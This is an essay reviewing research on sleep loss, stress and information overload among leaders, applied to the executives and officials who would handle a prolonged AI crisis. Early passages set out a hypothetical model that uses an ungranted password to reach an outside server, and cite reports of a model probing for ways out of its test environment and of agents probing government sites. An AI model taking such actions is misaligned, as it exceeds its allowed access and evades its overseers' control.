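# Protecting the judgment and health of key decision-makers during a prolonged AI crisis

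## What an AI crisis would ask of the people in charge

An AI crisis is a period of days to months in which developments in artificial intelligence force repeated high-stakes decisions faster than normal procedures allow. A small number of executives, safety specialists and officials would make most of those decisions while short of sleep, alarmed, behind on their messages and unsure whether they were doing the right thing. There is a large, long-established body of research on how people hold up under such conditions, but it comes from hospitals, armies, cockpits, finance ministries and sleep laboratories, and little of it concerns AI. The practical question is which ways of protecting these people's health and judgment that research supports. Judgment here means weighing options, noticing that a plan is failing and changing it, which is more demanding than staying awake.

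In a hypothetical case, monitoring software at a company that trains large AI models flags a problem late on a Thursday. Partway through a long test, an unreleased model has used a password nobody gave it to reach a server outside the company. The chief executive, the head of safety and the engineer who leads training must decide whether to halt training, whom to tell and when to resume.

Halting, disclosing and resuming each involve more than one decision. A halt ordered on Thursday night rests on a few lines of a log, and leaders may have to reconsider it by Saturday if the engineers have found two more episodes or a harmless explanation for the first. Telling the server's owner is easy to justify, but leaders must also decide what to tell the board, the regulator, the government's testing institute and rival companies whose models may do the same, knowing that their account may turn out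 wrong a week later. Resuming is harder in one respect, because no alarm forces the decision. Somebody has to declare, perhaps in the fourth week, that the repairs are good enough, while customers are waiting and some of the engineers are opposed.

OpenAI faced versions of all three questions in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that the company paused and then partly resumed internal use of a model that kept looking for ways out of its test environment. In September, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox to tell Australia about a June intrusion into government websites, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). It also promised to resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

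Written procedures cover part of what the people in charge must do in an AI crisis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan under which staff judge whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify internal teams. Response teams then contain the problem and look for its root cause, scope and impact. Frontier AI laws require some outside reports and set deadlines for them. The company also considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", which the procedure leaves to a person's judgment.

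### Why so few people can decide

Key personnel are the few people whose authority or knowledge a decision requires. The most obvious reason they are few is that few people have the legal authority to decide. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A 2025 forum post, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, pointed out that the framework does not name the group's members. The group's head at the time had held the post for two months. OpenAI may have changed this arrangement since. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company dissolved its Preparedness team and moved the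 duties to other groups.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules by which it matches safeguards to a model's dangers (Anthropic, 2023). The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. A 2025 version committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under rules in place since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, may request outside review of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers and must receive regular briefings. In the same month, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it, so such a pause would depend on the judgment of whoever makes that decision.

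Secrecy further limits who can stand in for a decision-maker. In 2024, Anthropic outlined security measures that included several levels of clearance and separate permissions for each role, so that a single intruder or disloyal employee could reach only part of what the company knows. There are good reasons for these measures, but they also mean that a capable colleague may lack the clearance to take over for the night.

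A crisis would also require rare expertise. OpenAI says that deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is partly a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how far the tests can be trusted. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Few people can make such an assessment, and not all of them can explain it to a minister.

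For the same reasons, a few people are also key outside the companies. In a government testing institute, they would be the director, who can issue a warning in the institute's name, and the one or two specialists who tested that model and know what the tests missed. In the government itself, they would be the minister or agency head with the legal power to act, the adviser who can translate the technical findings, and the official the company trusts enough to call. If one of these people is asleep, ill or worn out, the decision is either delayed or made without the authority, knowledge or trust that person would have provided.

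### Four pressures

Sleep loss can be total sleep deprivation, which means one or more nights with no sleep, or sleep restriction, which means several nights in a row with too little. In the invented case, the people in charge get no sleep on the first night and too little in the weeks that follow, because calls from other time zones keep them up late and wake them early.

Acute stress is the body's short-term reaction to events that a person perceives as unpredictable or beyond their control, such as the first alert or a call from a journalist who already knows about the incident. Information overload begins when more information arrives than a person or team can process before a decision is due. OpenAI expects to learn of incidents through channels including automated monitoring, its own employees, users, regulators and the press, and in a serious case reports would arrive through all of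 them at once.

Decision-makers face moral pressure when every option may wrong somebody. Disclosing a weakness may alert attackers to it, while keeping it secret may leave another organisation exposed. Colleagues may also question decision-makers' motives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees with direct knowledge of unreleased models feared executives would choose profit over safety. People who do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their own moral code can suffer lasting distress, which psychologists call moral injury.

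Burnout, which differs from all four, is a state of exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic work stress. Someone can be very tired after one bad night without being burnt out, or burnt out despite sleeping well all week. The remedies therefore differ. Someone who was up all Thursday night needs to go to bed, while someone who has slept five hours a night for three weeks needs several full nights of sleep and a different rota. Sleep alone does not change the workload that caused a person's burnout.

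### What happens in the body

Two processes control when people sleep and largely determine how alert they are while awake. Borbély (2022), in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, traces the standard account to his experiments on rats and then on people kept awake for 40.5 hours. One process is a pressure to sleep, which builds while people are awake and falls while they sleep. The review *Postoperative cognitive dysfunction* (2024) explains that this pressure comes partly from adenosine, a substance that accumulates while the brain is busy and reduces activity in the circuits that keep people awake. The other process is the body clock, which follows a cycle of about 24 hours regardless of what people have been doing.

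The early model put numbers on the pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, with S₀ as the starting value and t in hours, the 1984 version comes to roughly this:

- awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)
- asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

Sixteen hours awake raises sleep pressure by about 58% of the gap between its morning level and its maximum. Four hours of sleep removes about 61% of the pressure, and eight hours removes about 85%. Because the second four hours remove only about another 24%, a busy executive might conclude from these figures alone that four hours is nearly enough.

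Later experiments count against that conclusion. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews forty years of tests, many of them his own. Researchers measure sleep pressure by the slow electrical waves of deep sleep. After about 40 hours awake, these waves rise to around 140% of their normal level. After seven nights with only six hours in bed, they rise by just 6%. During such restriction the waves level off within a few days, but average daytime performance across many tests keeps getting worse. Once normal sleep resumes, the waves return to their usual level after one night, while some brain functions may take several days to recover. So weeks of short nights do damage that the model's main measure barely reflects, and one good night is weak evidence that a person has recovered.

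Dijk reports that the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly in the evening, not in the afternoon as the first models assumed. Someone who has worked since seven in the morning can therefore feel quite capable at nine at night, agree to another session, and struggle a few hours later, when the clock no longer offsets the pressure to sleep. Artificial light late in the evening also tends to delay the clock.

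People who have just been woken are not fully alert because of sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. It typically clears in 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* (2020), though some studies found effects up to two hours later. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) adds that it is worse after earlier sleep loss, on waking from deep sleep, and around the low point of the body clock, which for most people falls between three and five in the morning. A 4 a.m. call to an executive in the third week of a crisis could meet all three conditions. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers woke junior officers early in the morning for a simulated crisis, and the officers made markedly worse decisions than a daytime comparison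 group. The paper's own test found that waking people at night did not make them cling more to an arbitrary first number, so sleep inertia seems to impair only some parts of decision-making.

Stress changes how people think within minutes. *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) divides the response into two phases. When someone perceives a threat, the core of the adrenal glands releases adrenaline. The outer layer releases cortisol more slowly, which frees energy for coping and then acts on the brain to shut off its own release. For the first 15 minutes or so, people become vigilant and fix on whatever stands out, while higher thinking is temporarily suppressed and simple, habitual responses take over. More than an hour after the event, cortisol's slower effects instead favour flexible strategies, goal-directed choice and putting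 the event into context.

On this account, stress is not purely harmful. Krugers and Joëls describe experiments in which people had to locate a card, either by its position in the room or by a cue right next to it. Under stress, they switched towards the nearby cue and still solved the task. But the switch also makes people more rigid, which may become apparent only when the situation changes. For the three people in the invented case, the timetable would suggest using the first fifteen minutes for rehearsed steps and leaving open questions for at least an hour, if the danger allows. This is harder to apply in a crisis with a new alarm every afternoon, because recent stress changes how a person responds to the next shock.

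### From students and soldiers to executives

That advice depends on findings from one group holding for another. Krugers and Joëls draw mainly on male animals, with parallels from human studies where available. The human evidence on stress and decision-making is itself mixed, and applying it to executives adds uncertainty. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (2017) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In one, acute stress impaired working memory and mental flexibility but improved the ability to hold back a response. In the other, stress affected decisions under uncertainty only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage.

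Studies have not found some of the expected effects of stress. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) reports an experiment on the shift towards habit that the two-phase account predicts; the data were about five times more likely if stress made no difference than if it did. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024) pooled 11 studies of whether stressed people are more likely to choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later, and found no consistent difference. These results give little support to the popular picture of stressed leaders as impulsive and short-sighted.

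Many of the experiments are also small. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016) compared 14 people who had gone through a standard stress test with 12 who had been reading. Two hours later, the stressed group gambled less when the choice concerned gains, but no differently when it concerned losses. Instead of using a stressful event, other researchers give volunteers drugs, such as hydrocortisone to imitate cortisol or yohimbine to raise noradrenaline, a close relative of adrenaline. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (2024) reviews this work. Giving a drug isolates the effect of one hormone, but it doesn't reproduce the combined strain of a board meeting, a lawsuit and a third week of short nights.

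Such studies differ from a prolonged AI crisis in three ways. First, the volunteers are mostly young and healthy, while heads of companies and agencies are older and have come through decades of selection, which may have favoured people who cope well on little sleep or merely those who believe they do. Second, a laboratory choice takes seconds and usually has a right answer that can be scored, whereas a decision to halt training may happen twice in a career, and nobody may ever learn whether it was correct. Third, most experiments last only hours or days, which is shorter than a prolonged crisis. Studies of doctors and soldiers narrow some of these gaps because they cover real work over long periods. But doctors and soldiers mostly repeat tasks they have trained for, while an executive facing a new kind of AI failure has experience of leading but not of that problem.

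Individual differences matter more than usual when there are only three people to protect. Dijk notes that slow-wave activity varies more between healthy people than it changes after a whole night without sleep. In *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia*, Lundholm, Honn and colleagues (2021) kept 20 healthy young adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions to see how far sleepiness after waking is a lasting personal trait. A company cannot use an average from such a group to predict how its own head of safety will think at four in the morning.

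Still, some laboratory findings apply to senior decision-makers more readily than others. Sleep pressure and the body clock affect senior people too, so it is only a modest extrapolation to say that a chief executive will perform worse after two weeks of short nights. How much worse, and at which part of the job, is far less certain. Findings about stress and risk-taking are harder to extrapolate, because the effect already varies between laboratory tasks. Remedies need to be tested directly, because a particular nap, course or rota may not prevent the harm even if the harm is correctly understood.

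## Leaders under threat and information overload, 1914 to 1981

### Two commanders who faltered

Helmuth von Moltke led the German army into the First World War as Chief of the General Staff and lost the post six weeks later. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain might stay out of the war and keep France out too, and he asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) reports that the request shattered Moltke and quotes his reply from his memoirs. Moltke told the Kaiser that a million men could not improvise an advance and that the army could move only according to plan, strong in the west and weak in the east.

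In the second week of September, French and British armies stopped the German advance at the river Marne. Moltke, far behind the front in Luxembourg, sent a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, by car to check on his armies, and two of them began to retreat the next day. Historians still argue about how much authority Hentsch had, because Moltke gave him his instructions orally. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, replaced the overburdened Moltke on 14 September and remained war minister as well until January 1915.

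Officers who saw Moltke in those weeks later described a broken man, and his health had been poor before the war began. How far his condition affected the campaign is disputed. There is strong evidence that he was in distress, but much weaker evidence that this lost the battle. After Germany's defeat, its official historians had good reason to defend the war plan and blame the general who carried it out, and Moltke could not answer them because he had died in 1916.

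Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff, faltered in May 1967, during the three weeks of waiting before the Six-Day War. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai desert, and Israeli ministers had not yet decided whether to fight. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) reports that Rabin was "visibly overstressed or suffering from nicotine poisoning" and was temporarily relieved of his duties. Ezer Weizman, the chief of operations, stood in for him. Rabin soon returned and commanded the army throughout the war.

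The two men later disagreed about whether Rabin had offered Weizman the post permanently, and neither was a neutral witness. Weizman's account appeared in a newspaper in April 1974, weeks before Rabin became prime minister, and Weizman had by then served in the cabinet for a rival party. But nobody disputes that the army had an officer available who knew the plans and had the rank to give orders, which allowed Rabin to rest.

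George added other leaders to the list, including Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, who came close to collapse after the failed Suez invasion of 1956. In all these cases, colleagues could see that something was wrong and had a chance to step in. George worried more about leaders who keep working while their judgment gets worse without anyone noticing.

### What Holsti found in the messages of 1914

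Ole Holsti, a political scientist at Stanford, looked for such hidden effects in published messages that the leaders of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia wrote between 27 June and 4 August 1914. He used content analysis, in which readers apply fixed rules to a text and count the statements that match. One set of statements treated time as a factor in a decision, and another described the options open to the writer's own country, its allies or its adversaries. Agreement between readers was 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

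Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods containing roughly equal amounts of documentation, which made the early periods long and the last ones short. He then ranked the periods by how often time came up, adjusting for the volume of text, and tested whether periods from 29 July onwards ranked higher than earlier ones. In a later summary that George quotes, Holsti reported that the number of messages grew enormously as stress increased. Leaders often ignored or rejected information that did not fit what they expected or wanted. They felt more pressed for time and thought more about immediate consequences than distant ones. They saw few and shrinking options for themselves and their allies, but believed their adversaries were relatively free to choose.

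The Kaiser's papers show the change. On 28 July he wrote that every reason for war had dropped away. A few days later he wrote that he now had to mobilise too, and he telegraphed Tsar Nicholas II of Russia that the tsar could still avert disaster.

A leader who claims to have no choice may only be bargaining. Holsti considered this possibility but found that the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes, differed little from the rest. It is harder to answer the objection that the leaders' options really were disappearing. Levy used rational choice theory to analyse the same crisis and concluded that alliances, interests and domestic problems had made war likely before the first telegram was sent, and that leaders had only a little room to manoeuvre.

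Levy's argument may explain why each government felt trapped, but not why each believed that the other side was free. If they were all trapped, each misjudged its opponents. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found a similar distortion in British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents. Their reports increasingly emphasised the desire for power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's.

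All this evidence comes from a single crisis, and the test of time pressure compared only twelve periods. Holsti conceded that a social scientist might reject his hypotheses if later work found the same pattern in only one crisis out of ten. He added that one in ten would still be alarming when nuclear weapons exist.

### From threat to a narrow choice

In 1977 the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann offered an explanation of why some people under threat search carefully for a way out while others panic. In their account, the response depends on how a person answers four questions:

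- Is there a serious risk if I carry on as before?
- Is there a serious risk if I change course?
- Can I realistically hope to find something better?
- Is there enough time to look for it?

Someone who answers no to the first question carries on, and someone who answers no to the second switches to the obvious alternative without much thought. People who see danger in both staying and changing course, and have no hope of a better option, tend to avoid the decision by putting it off or exaggerating the merits of one option. People who have hope but think they have no time fall into what Janis and Mann called "hypervigilance". They search frantically, jump back and forth between options and grab whichever one promises quick relief. Only people who answer yes to all four questions are likely to weigh their options properly.

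On this account, a mistaken belief about a deadline can do as much harm as a real deadline. In the invented case of a model that reaches an outside server, the chief executive may believe that the company must publish a full explanation by morning. If a colleague finds that the law requires only a short notice by then, the executive has reason to keep considering other explanations.

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton extended the argument from individuals to whole organisations. They defined a threat as an outside event that people perceive as likely to harm their vital interests. They argued that under threat, people attend to less information and use fewer channels to get it, while control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it knows best. Amabile and Conti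 (1999) later used the same definition of threat in studying a company that was cutting jobs.

A familiar response works well against a familiar threat but causes trouble when the threat is new, because the people who could see that it is new have less say and leaders hear less from them. In 1914 the familiar response was the mobilisation plan. Russian generals objected to mobilising against Austria alone because nobody had drawn up a plan for it, and Moltke made much the same objection to the Kaiser. But the Russian and German plans had both become rigid in peacetime, so the crisis that exposed this rigidity cannot have been its only cause.

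Staw and his colleagues built their case by reviewing earlier research and collected no new data. Over forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that the idea had become popular but had developed little. Researchers had often strayed from its assumptions, and they still need to establish which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions. George had also described contrary evidence that stress can loosen an organisation's routines and make it search more widely for information, unless time is very short or one crisis follows another. A prolonged AI crisis might well involve both of those conditions.

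### How information overload works

Information overload begins as a queue, and a person who seems to be coping well can fall badly behind after a small increase in messages. Suppose messages reach an executive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and the executive can handle an average of μ an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a message's arrival to the end of its handling is 1/(μ − λ) hours. If the executive can handle ten messages an hour, this time is half an hour when eight arrive per hour, an hour when nine arrive, and two hours when nine and a half arrive. Once arrivals exceed ten an hour, the backlog grows for as long as the rush lasts.

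Interruptions lengthen the queue because a person needs time to resume work after each one, which reduces capacity. If interruptions cut this executive's capacity from ten messages an hour to nine and a half while nine still arrive, the average delay doubles from one hour to two. People who get no answer then send reminders, which add to the queue. Centralised control also adds to it, because staff pass up questions they would normally settle themselves. The same arithmetic applies to people who monitor the output of AI systems.

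James G. Miller, an American researcher whose work Holsti drew on, described in 1960 how people and groups cope with too much input. They let messages queue, filter them, skip some, answer less precisely, make more mistakes or give up. Filtering is necessary, but it can hide the most important news. An assistant who passes on only what the executive has asked about may hold back the first report showing that the executive is asking about the wrong thing. Skipping a message is worse than delaying it in one respect, because the sender may assume that the executive has read it and decided to do nothing.

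Small errors also go uncorrected. On 25 July 1914 Nicholas II approved his ministers' decision to mobilise four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added the words "and Baltic" in his own hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet would be a hostile act towards Germany. The Kaiser soon cited Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic as a reason to bring his own fleet home. The ministers may have been overloaded or merely deferential, but the record does not show which.

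A leader who cannot read everything depends heavily on whoever spoke to them last. Late in the crisis, Holsti recounts, the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and a general browbeat the wavering tsar into ordering general mobilisation. Sazonov then telephoned the army's chief of staff and told him he could now smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. That would have left the tsar no quick way to cancel the order if he changed his mind again.

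One weakness in applying this account to 1914 is that Holsti could show that messages multiplied but, as he acknowledged, had no settled measure of when they became too many. The increase might also mean that governments were trying hard to consult one another.

### Stress and risk in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can apply stress deliberately. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) reported that stress weakened working memory and mental flexibility. This would make it harder to compare several options or drop a failing plan. The finding fits the threat-rigidity thesis fairly well for individuals, but it is not evidence that organisations centralise control.

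*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* does not support Holsti's finding about the immediate future, but choosing between €20 today and €40 in a month is a poor proxy for deciding whether to mobilise an army.

The effect of stress on risk-taking depends partly on timing. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner* describes an experiment in which participants chose between a certain 10 Swiss francs and a chance of winning 20. Soon after a stressful event, stressed participants accepted worse odds than those who had not been stressed. The difference later disappeared.

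*Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues, 2014) came closer to the conditions of a long crisis. Earlier research had found that London traders' average cortisol level rose by 68% over eight days as markets became more volatile. The researchers tried to reproduce that rise in 36 volunteers aged 20 to 36. Twenty-eight took hydrocortisone for one eight-day period and a placebo for another, in random order. The other eight took a placebo both times, to check whether practice alone changed their choices. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking what.

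Cortisol in the volunteers' saliva rose by 69% over the eight days. On each of four visits they chose one lottery from each of 45 pairs, knowing that one of their choices would be paid out in real money. Kandasamy and colleagues found no significant change in appetite for risk shortly after the first dose, but by the end the volunteers clearly preferred safer lotteries.

On hydrocortisone, volunteers would accept a certain £14 in place of a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, compared with £25 on placebo. These figures assume that a person values a win of x pounds at x^r, where a lower r means more caution, so the toss is worth the same to them as a certain 100 × 0.5^(1/r) pounds. The average r was 0.50 on placebo and 0.35 on hydrocortisone. Men on the hormone also gave more weight to small probabilities than women did.

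Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, reported the opposite effect after giving 34 young men a single large dose of hydrocortisone (100 mg). The men then put more of their money into riskier assets in a trading game. Other experiments in *Do stress hormones influence choice?* had mixed results. In one, 40 mg of hydrocortisone led people to choose riskier gambles, while in another, 50 mg of cortisone had no effect.

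These experiments are weak evidence that leaders are reckless on the first night and timid by the second week, because they used different tasks and doses, and only one raised cortisol for more than a few hours. Sleep loss also has separate effects on risk-taking. Even if leaders reliably became more cautious, a company could not predict from that what its chief executive would do. A cautious executive might halt training because the model looks dangerous, or keep it running because halting seems to put the company's future at risk.

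### The Cuban missile crisis

Moltke and Rabin are well known partly because they faltered, so we can learn little from cases like theirs about how often leaders do well under strain. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the obvious case to contrast with 1914.

When President Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, he and his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. By the end of that week they had settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to respond and still allowed a strike later. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces how the group's thinking changed over two weeks and led to a new policy.

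The group managed this even though some of its members were struggling. Theodore Sorensen, one of the advisers, later wrote that he had seen fatigue numb the good sense of normally articulate men. In 1984 a high official of the Kennedy administration told George that two important advisers had become passive and unable to do their jobs. Their colleagues noticed and were able to take over their duties because the group had enough other capable people.

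It also had several days before the American public learned of the missiles. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision forced on them in the first 24 hours would have been far more dangerous. His view agrees with Janis and Mann's account, in which the time available for deliberation is central.

These recollections should be read with some caution. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes early insider accounts that made heroes of the Kennedy brothers, and later ones that still described the outcome as a victory. George's informant served in the same administration and did not name the two advisers. The change from air strike to blockade also came in the first week, before the group was most tired. The peaceful outcome was also partly due to luck, since a Soviet unit shot down an American aircraft over Cuba on 27 October without Moscow's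 approval and Kennedy chose not to retaliate.

A research project led by Michael Brecher studied crises more systematically. Its first four volumes, which George reviewed, covered cases including the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Soviet decision to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. The quality of decisions often improved or stayed acceptable in important respects during a crisis. But the researchers had no direct measure of stress, so they could not easily tell moderate strain from severe.

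That gap matters because psychologists commonly describe stress and performance with an inverted U, in which performance improves as stress rises to a certain point and then gets worse. George points out that this point varies between people, between tasks and even from one occasion to the next. The curve therefore fits both Moltke and Kennedy in hindsight, but an organisation can't use it to predict which of its leaders is about to falter.

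George wanted the government to review the medical support available to top officials, including advice on fatigue and on the use of sleeping pills and amphetamines in a long crisis. He left the effects of sleep deprivation out of his study because he lacked the specialist knowledge to cover them.

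## How sleep loss was found to damage judgment, 1970s to 2015

Sleep researchers could have filled that gap for George, and in the mid-1980s most would have reassured him. Their experiments suggested that a night without sleep mainly harmed performance on dull work. By that reasoning, a general or minister who missed a night's sleep during a crisis would find the work interesting enough to try harder and decide about as well as usual.

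### Why commanders seemed safe

*The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) traces this belief to experiments with very simple tasks, such as pressing a button at a signal. After a night awake people do such tasks badly, and the more tedious the task, the sooner their performance drops. But the harm largely disappeared when researchers told people their scores, paid them for good results or sent the signals faster. Performance on IQ tests, critical reasoning and well-practised logic problems held up for 36 hours or more without sleep.

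R. T. Wilkinson, a leading researcher in the field, concluded that sleep loss lowers general arousal and has no more specific effect. As late as 1992 he advised colleagues against tests that were complex, interesting, varied or short, because tired people could rouse themselves to do those normally. The advice was sensible for measuring sleepiness, but it discouraged researchers from testing anything that resembled a commander's job, so they had little chance of finding out whether sleep loss impaired commanders' work.

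An experiment that Wilkinson himself reported in 1964 might have alerted researchers to the problem. Trained naval personnel played two simulated battle games. In one they tracked and intercepted targets, and they did this as well without sleep as with it. In the other they had to plan ahead and weigh the pros and cons of each move, and they did much worse after 30 hours awake. Wilkinson thought the second game had bored them. Harrison and Horne point out that it also demanded far more planning and imagination, which explains the result just as well and is much more worrying.

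Armies wanted a firmer answer because night-vision equipment and better vehicles now let them fight around the clock. HumRRO, a research office working for the US Army, searched the psychological literature and military records for evidence on people who work for 48 hours or more. It found little evidence, and much of it was contradictory.

### The artillery teams

In 1977 American military researchers tested four teams that normally directed artillery fire. Banderet, Stokes and colleagues published the results in *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* in 1981. These teams work behind the front, receive requests by radio and calculate how to aim the guns at targets the gun crews cannot see. Each team had five male volunteers, aged 18 to 24, from the 82nd Airborne Division. They worked in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber while researchers played the troops on the radio and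 the gun crews on the telephone. The script repeated equivalent demands every six hours so that the researchers could compare a team's work on the second night with its work on the first morning.

Two teams knew they might have to continue for 86 hours. The other two worked for 38 hours, rested for 34 and then worked another 38.

Some requests were for new targets, which the team had to deal with at once, and the role players complained if the answer was late or wrong. The team received other targets in advance. It was supposed to prepare the firing data for these when it had time, in case somebody called for it later, but nobody complained if the preparation was late.

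All four teams stayed generally accurate on the urgent requests, even just before they stopped, though three took over 35% longer to calculate routine adjustments. The two teams with the open-ended task became much worse at preparing new targets. Banderet and colleagues treated each team as a queue, like the overloaded executive's inbox, and scored it from 0% if it never processed a request to 100% if it processed every request instantly. On that scale, one team's preparation score fell from 77% to 33% and the other's from 77% to 18%.

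The most neglected job was updating the prepared data for changes in the weather. One man was responsible for it, and nobody asked for the results or checked his work. The two teams left about 95% and 88% of these updates undone. One team withdrew after 45 hours, at four in the morning. The other withdrew after 48 hours, having made several errors that would have endangered its own side's troops in a real battle.

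So tired people may still respond when others prompt them but stop doing what they have to remember for themselves. In the hypothetical case of the model that reached an outside server, the chief executive might answer every question from the regulator correctly on Saturday but forget to ask whether Thursday's explanation still fits the evidence.

Besides sleep loss, the two teams that broke down also differed from the others in skill. They had mastered the job less well at the start and were already further behind than the others at 36 hours. Banderet and colleagues suspected that the prospect of an 86-hour stretch had affected them early. They concluded that well-trained teams could function for 38 hours without sleep, though somewhat more slowly. They also found that time off did not guarantee rest. The night before his second 38-hour stretch, one team's officer slept for only an hour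 in a quiet dormitory.

A more dramatic account of this experiment has since circulated. Belenky, Penetar and colleagues write in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* that after about 24 hours the teams stopped updating their maps and no longer knew where friendly and enemy units were. Early on they would question an order to fire on a hospital, but later they would fire without hesitation. The 1981 report doesn't mention orders to fire on a hospital. It does describe a radio operator who left about 30% of reports on units' positions undecoded at first and about 80% by the end, which fits the claim about maps. The report presented only selected data, so the hospital story may come from material it left out, but without figures the story remains an anecdote.

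Belenky interviewed soldiers after a similar failure in the 1991 Gulf War. A platoon of six American armoured vehicles had halted in a line after more than 48 hours of operations with short, broken sleep. At about one in the morning, a column of Iraqi vehicles ran into the line. Crews on the right then destroyed two American vehicles on the left, believing they were firing forwards. They aimed accurately but had lost track of which way they were facing. All the Americans survived. Nobody had measured the crews' sleep, and rested soldiers can also lose their bearings at night among burning vehicles, so the case illustrates the artillery findings but adds little evidence for them.

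Belenky and colleagues had better evidence about who gets too little sleep. During two-week exercises in the Californian desert, squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while staff at battalion and brigade headquarters, who had the widest responsibilities, averaged little more than four. The junior soldiers improved as the exercises went on. Towards the end, the senior staff could respond if someone prompted them, but had trouble grasping the situation or acting on their own initiative.

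### A command post run by students

Robert Angus and Ronald Heslegrave, who worked for the Canadian defence department's environmental medicine institute, suspected that most studies had underestimated the damage from sleep loss. Researchers typically tested people every hour or two, or even once a day, and left them fairly idle in between, so a tired person could save effort for the test. For *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance* (1985), they therefore kept twelve female students from the University of Toronto busy for 54 hours.

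Each student worked alone in the role of duty officer in a brigade's command post. She read messages about a battle as they arrived, answered questions about them, filed summaries and moved coded pins on a wall map. The researchers gave short tests of reaction time, logic, coding and attention between messages. The students had breaks of 5 to 20 minutes to eat and use the bathroom, and experimenters watching on closed-circuit television woke anyone who fell asleep.

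The table gives the students' performance as a percentage of their starting level, with results from earlier and less demanding studies for comparison.

| Test | Angus and Heslegrave: first night, second night | Earlier studies: first night, second night |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction task | 76%, 43% | about 90%, 79–90% |
| Logical reasoning | 57%, 26% | 71%, 35% |
| Coding and decoding | 72%, 41% | no change, about 50% |
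| Listening for short tones | 66%, 38% | 60%, 35% |

The listening test took 30 minutes in Toronto and 50 minutes in the earlier study, which helps to explain why the earlier volunteers did slightly worse on it. The busy students declined more on everything else. Performance dropped sharply in the small hours of the first night, barely improved the next day, when the body clock normally helps, and dropped again on the second night.

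The students made few extra mistakes on the reaction, logic and coding tests, although these figures seem to contradict the belief that logical reasoning survives a night awake. They became slower, and since they could work at their own pace, they gave fewer correct answers per minute. A test that allowed plenty of time and counted only mistakes would have shown little harm. Three decades later, Fidock, Johnson and Stokes (2015), in *The Effect of Accumulated Sleep Loss on Usability*, found much the same in 13 military participants using a digital command system. After one night awake and two nights of five hours' sleep, the participants were less efficient but no less effective.

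The harm from slowness depends on the deadline. A safety lead who takes twice as long over a technical report does no damage if it is due tomorrow, but may do a great deal if the company must decide within the hour.

The Toronto study had no group that did the same work with normal sleep, so it cannot separate the effect of sleep loss from that of 54 hours of almost continuous mental effort. A real crisis would combine the two. The subjects were also students who had learned the job the day before, rather than commanders.

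### The question changes

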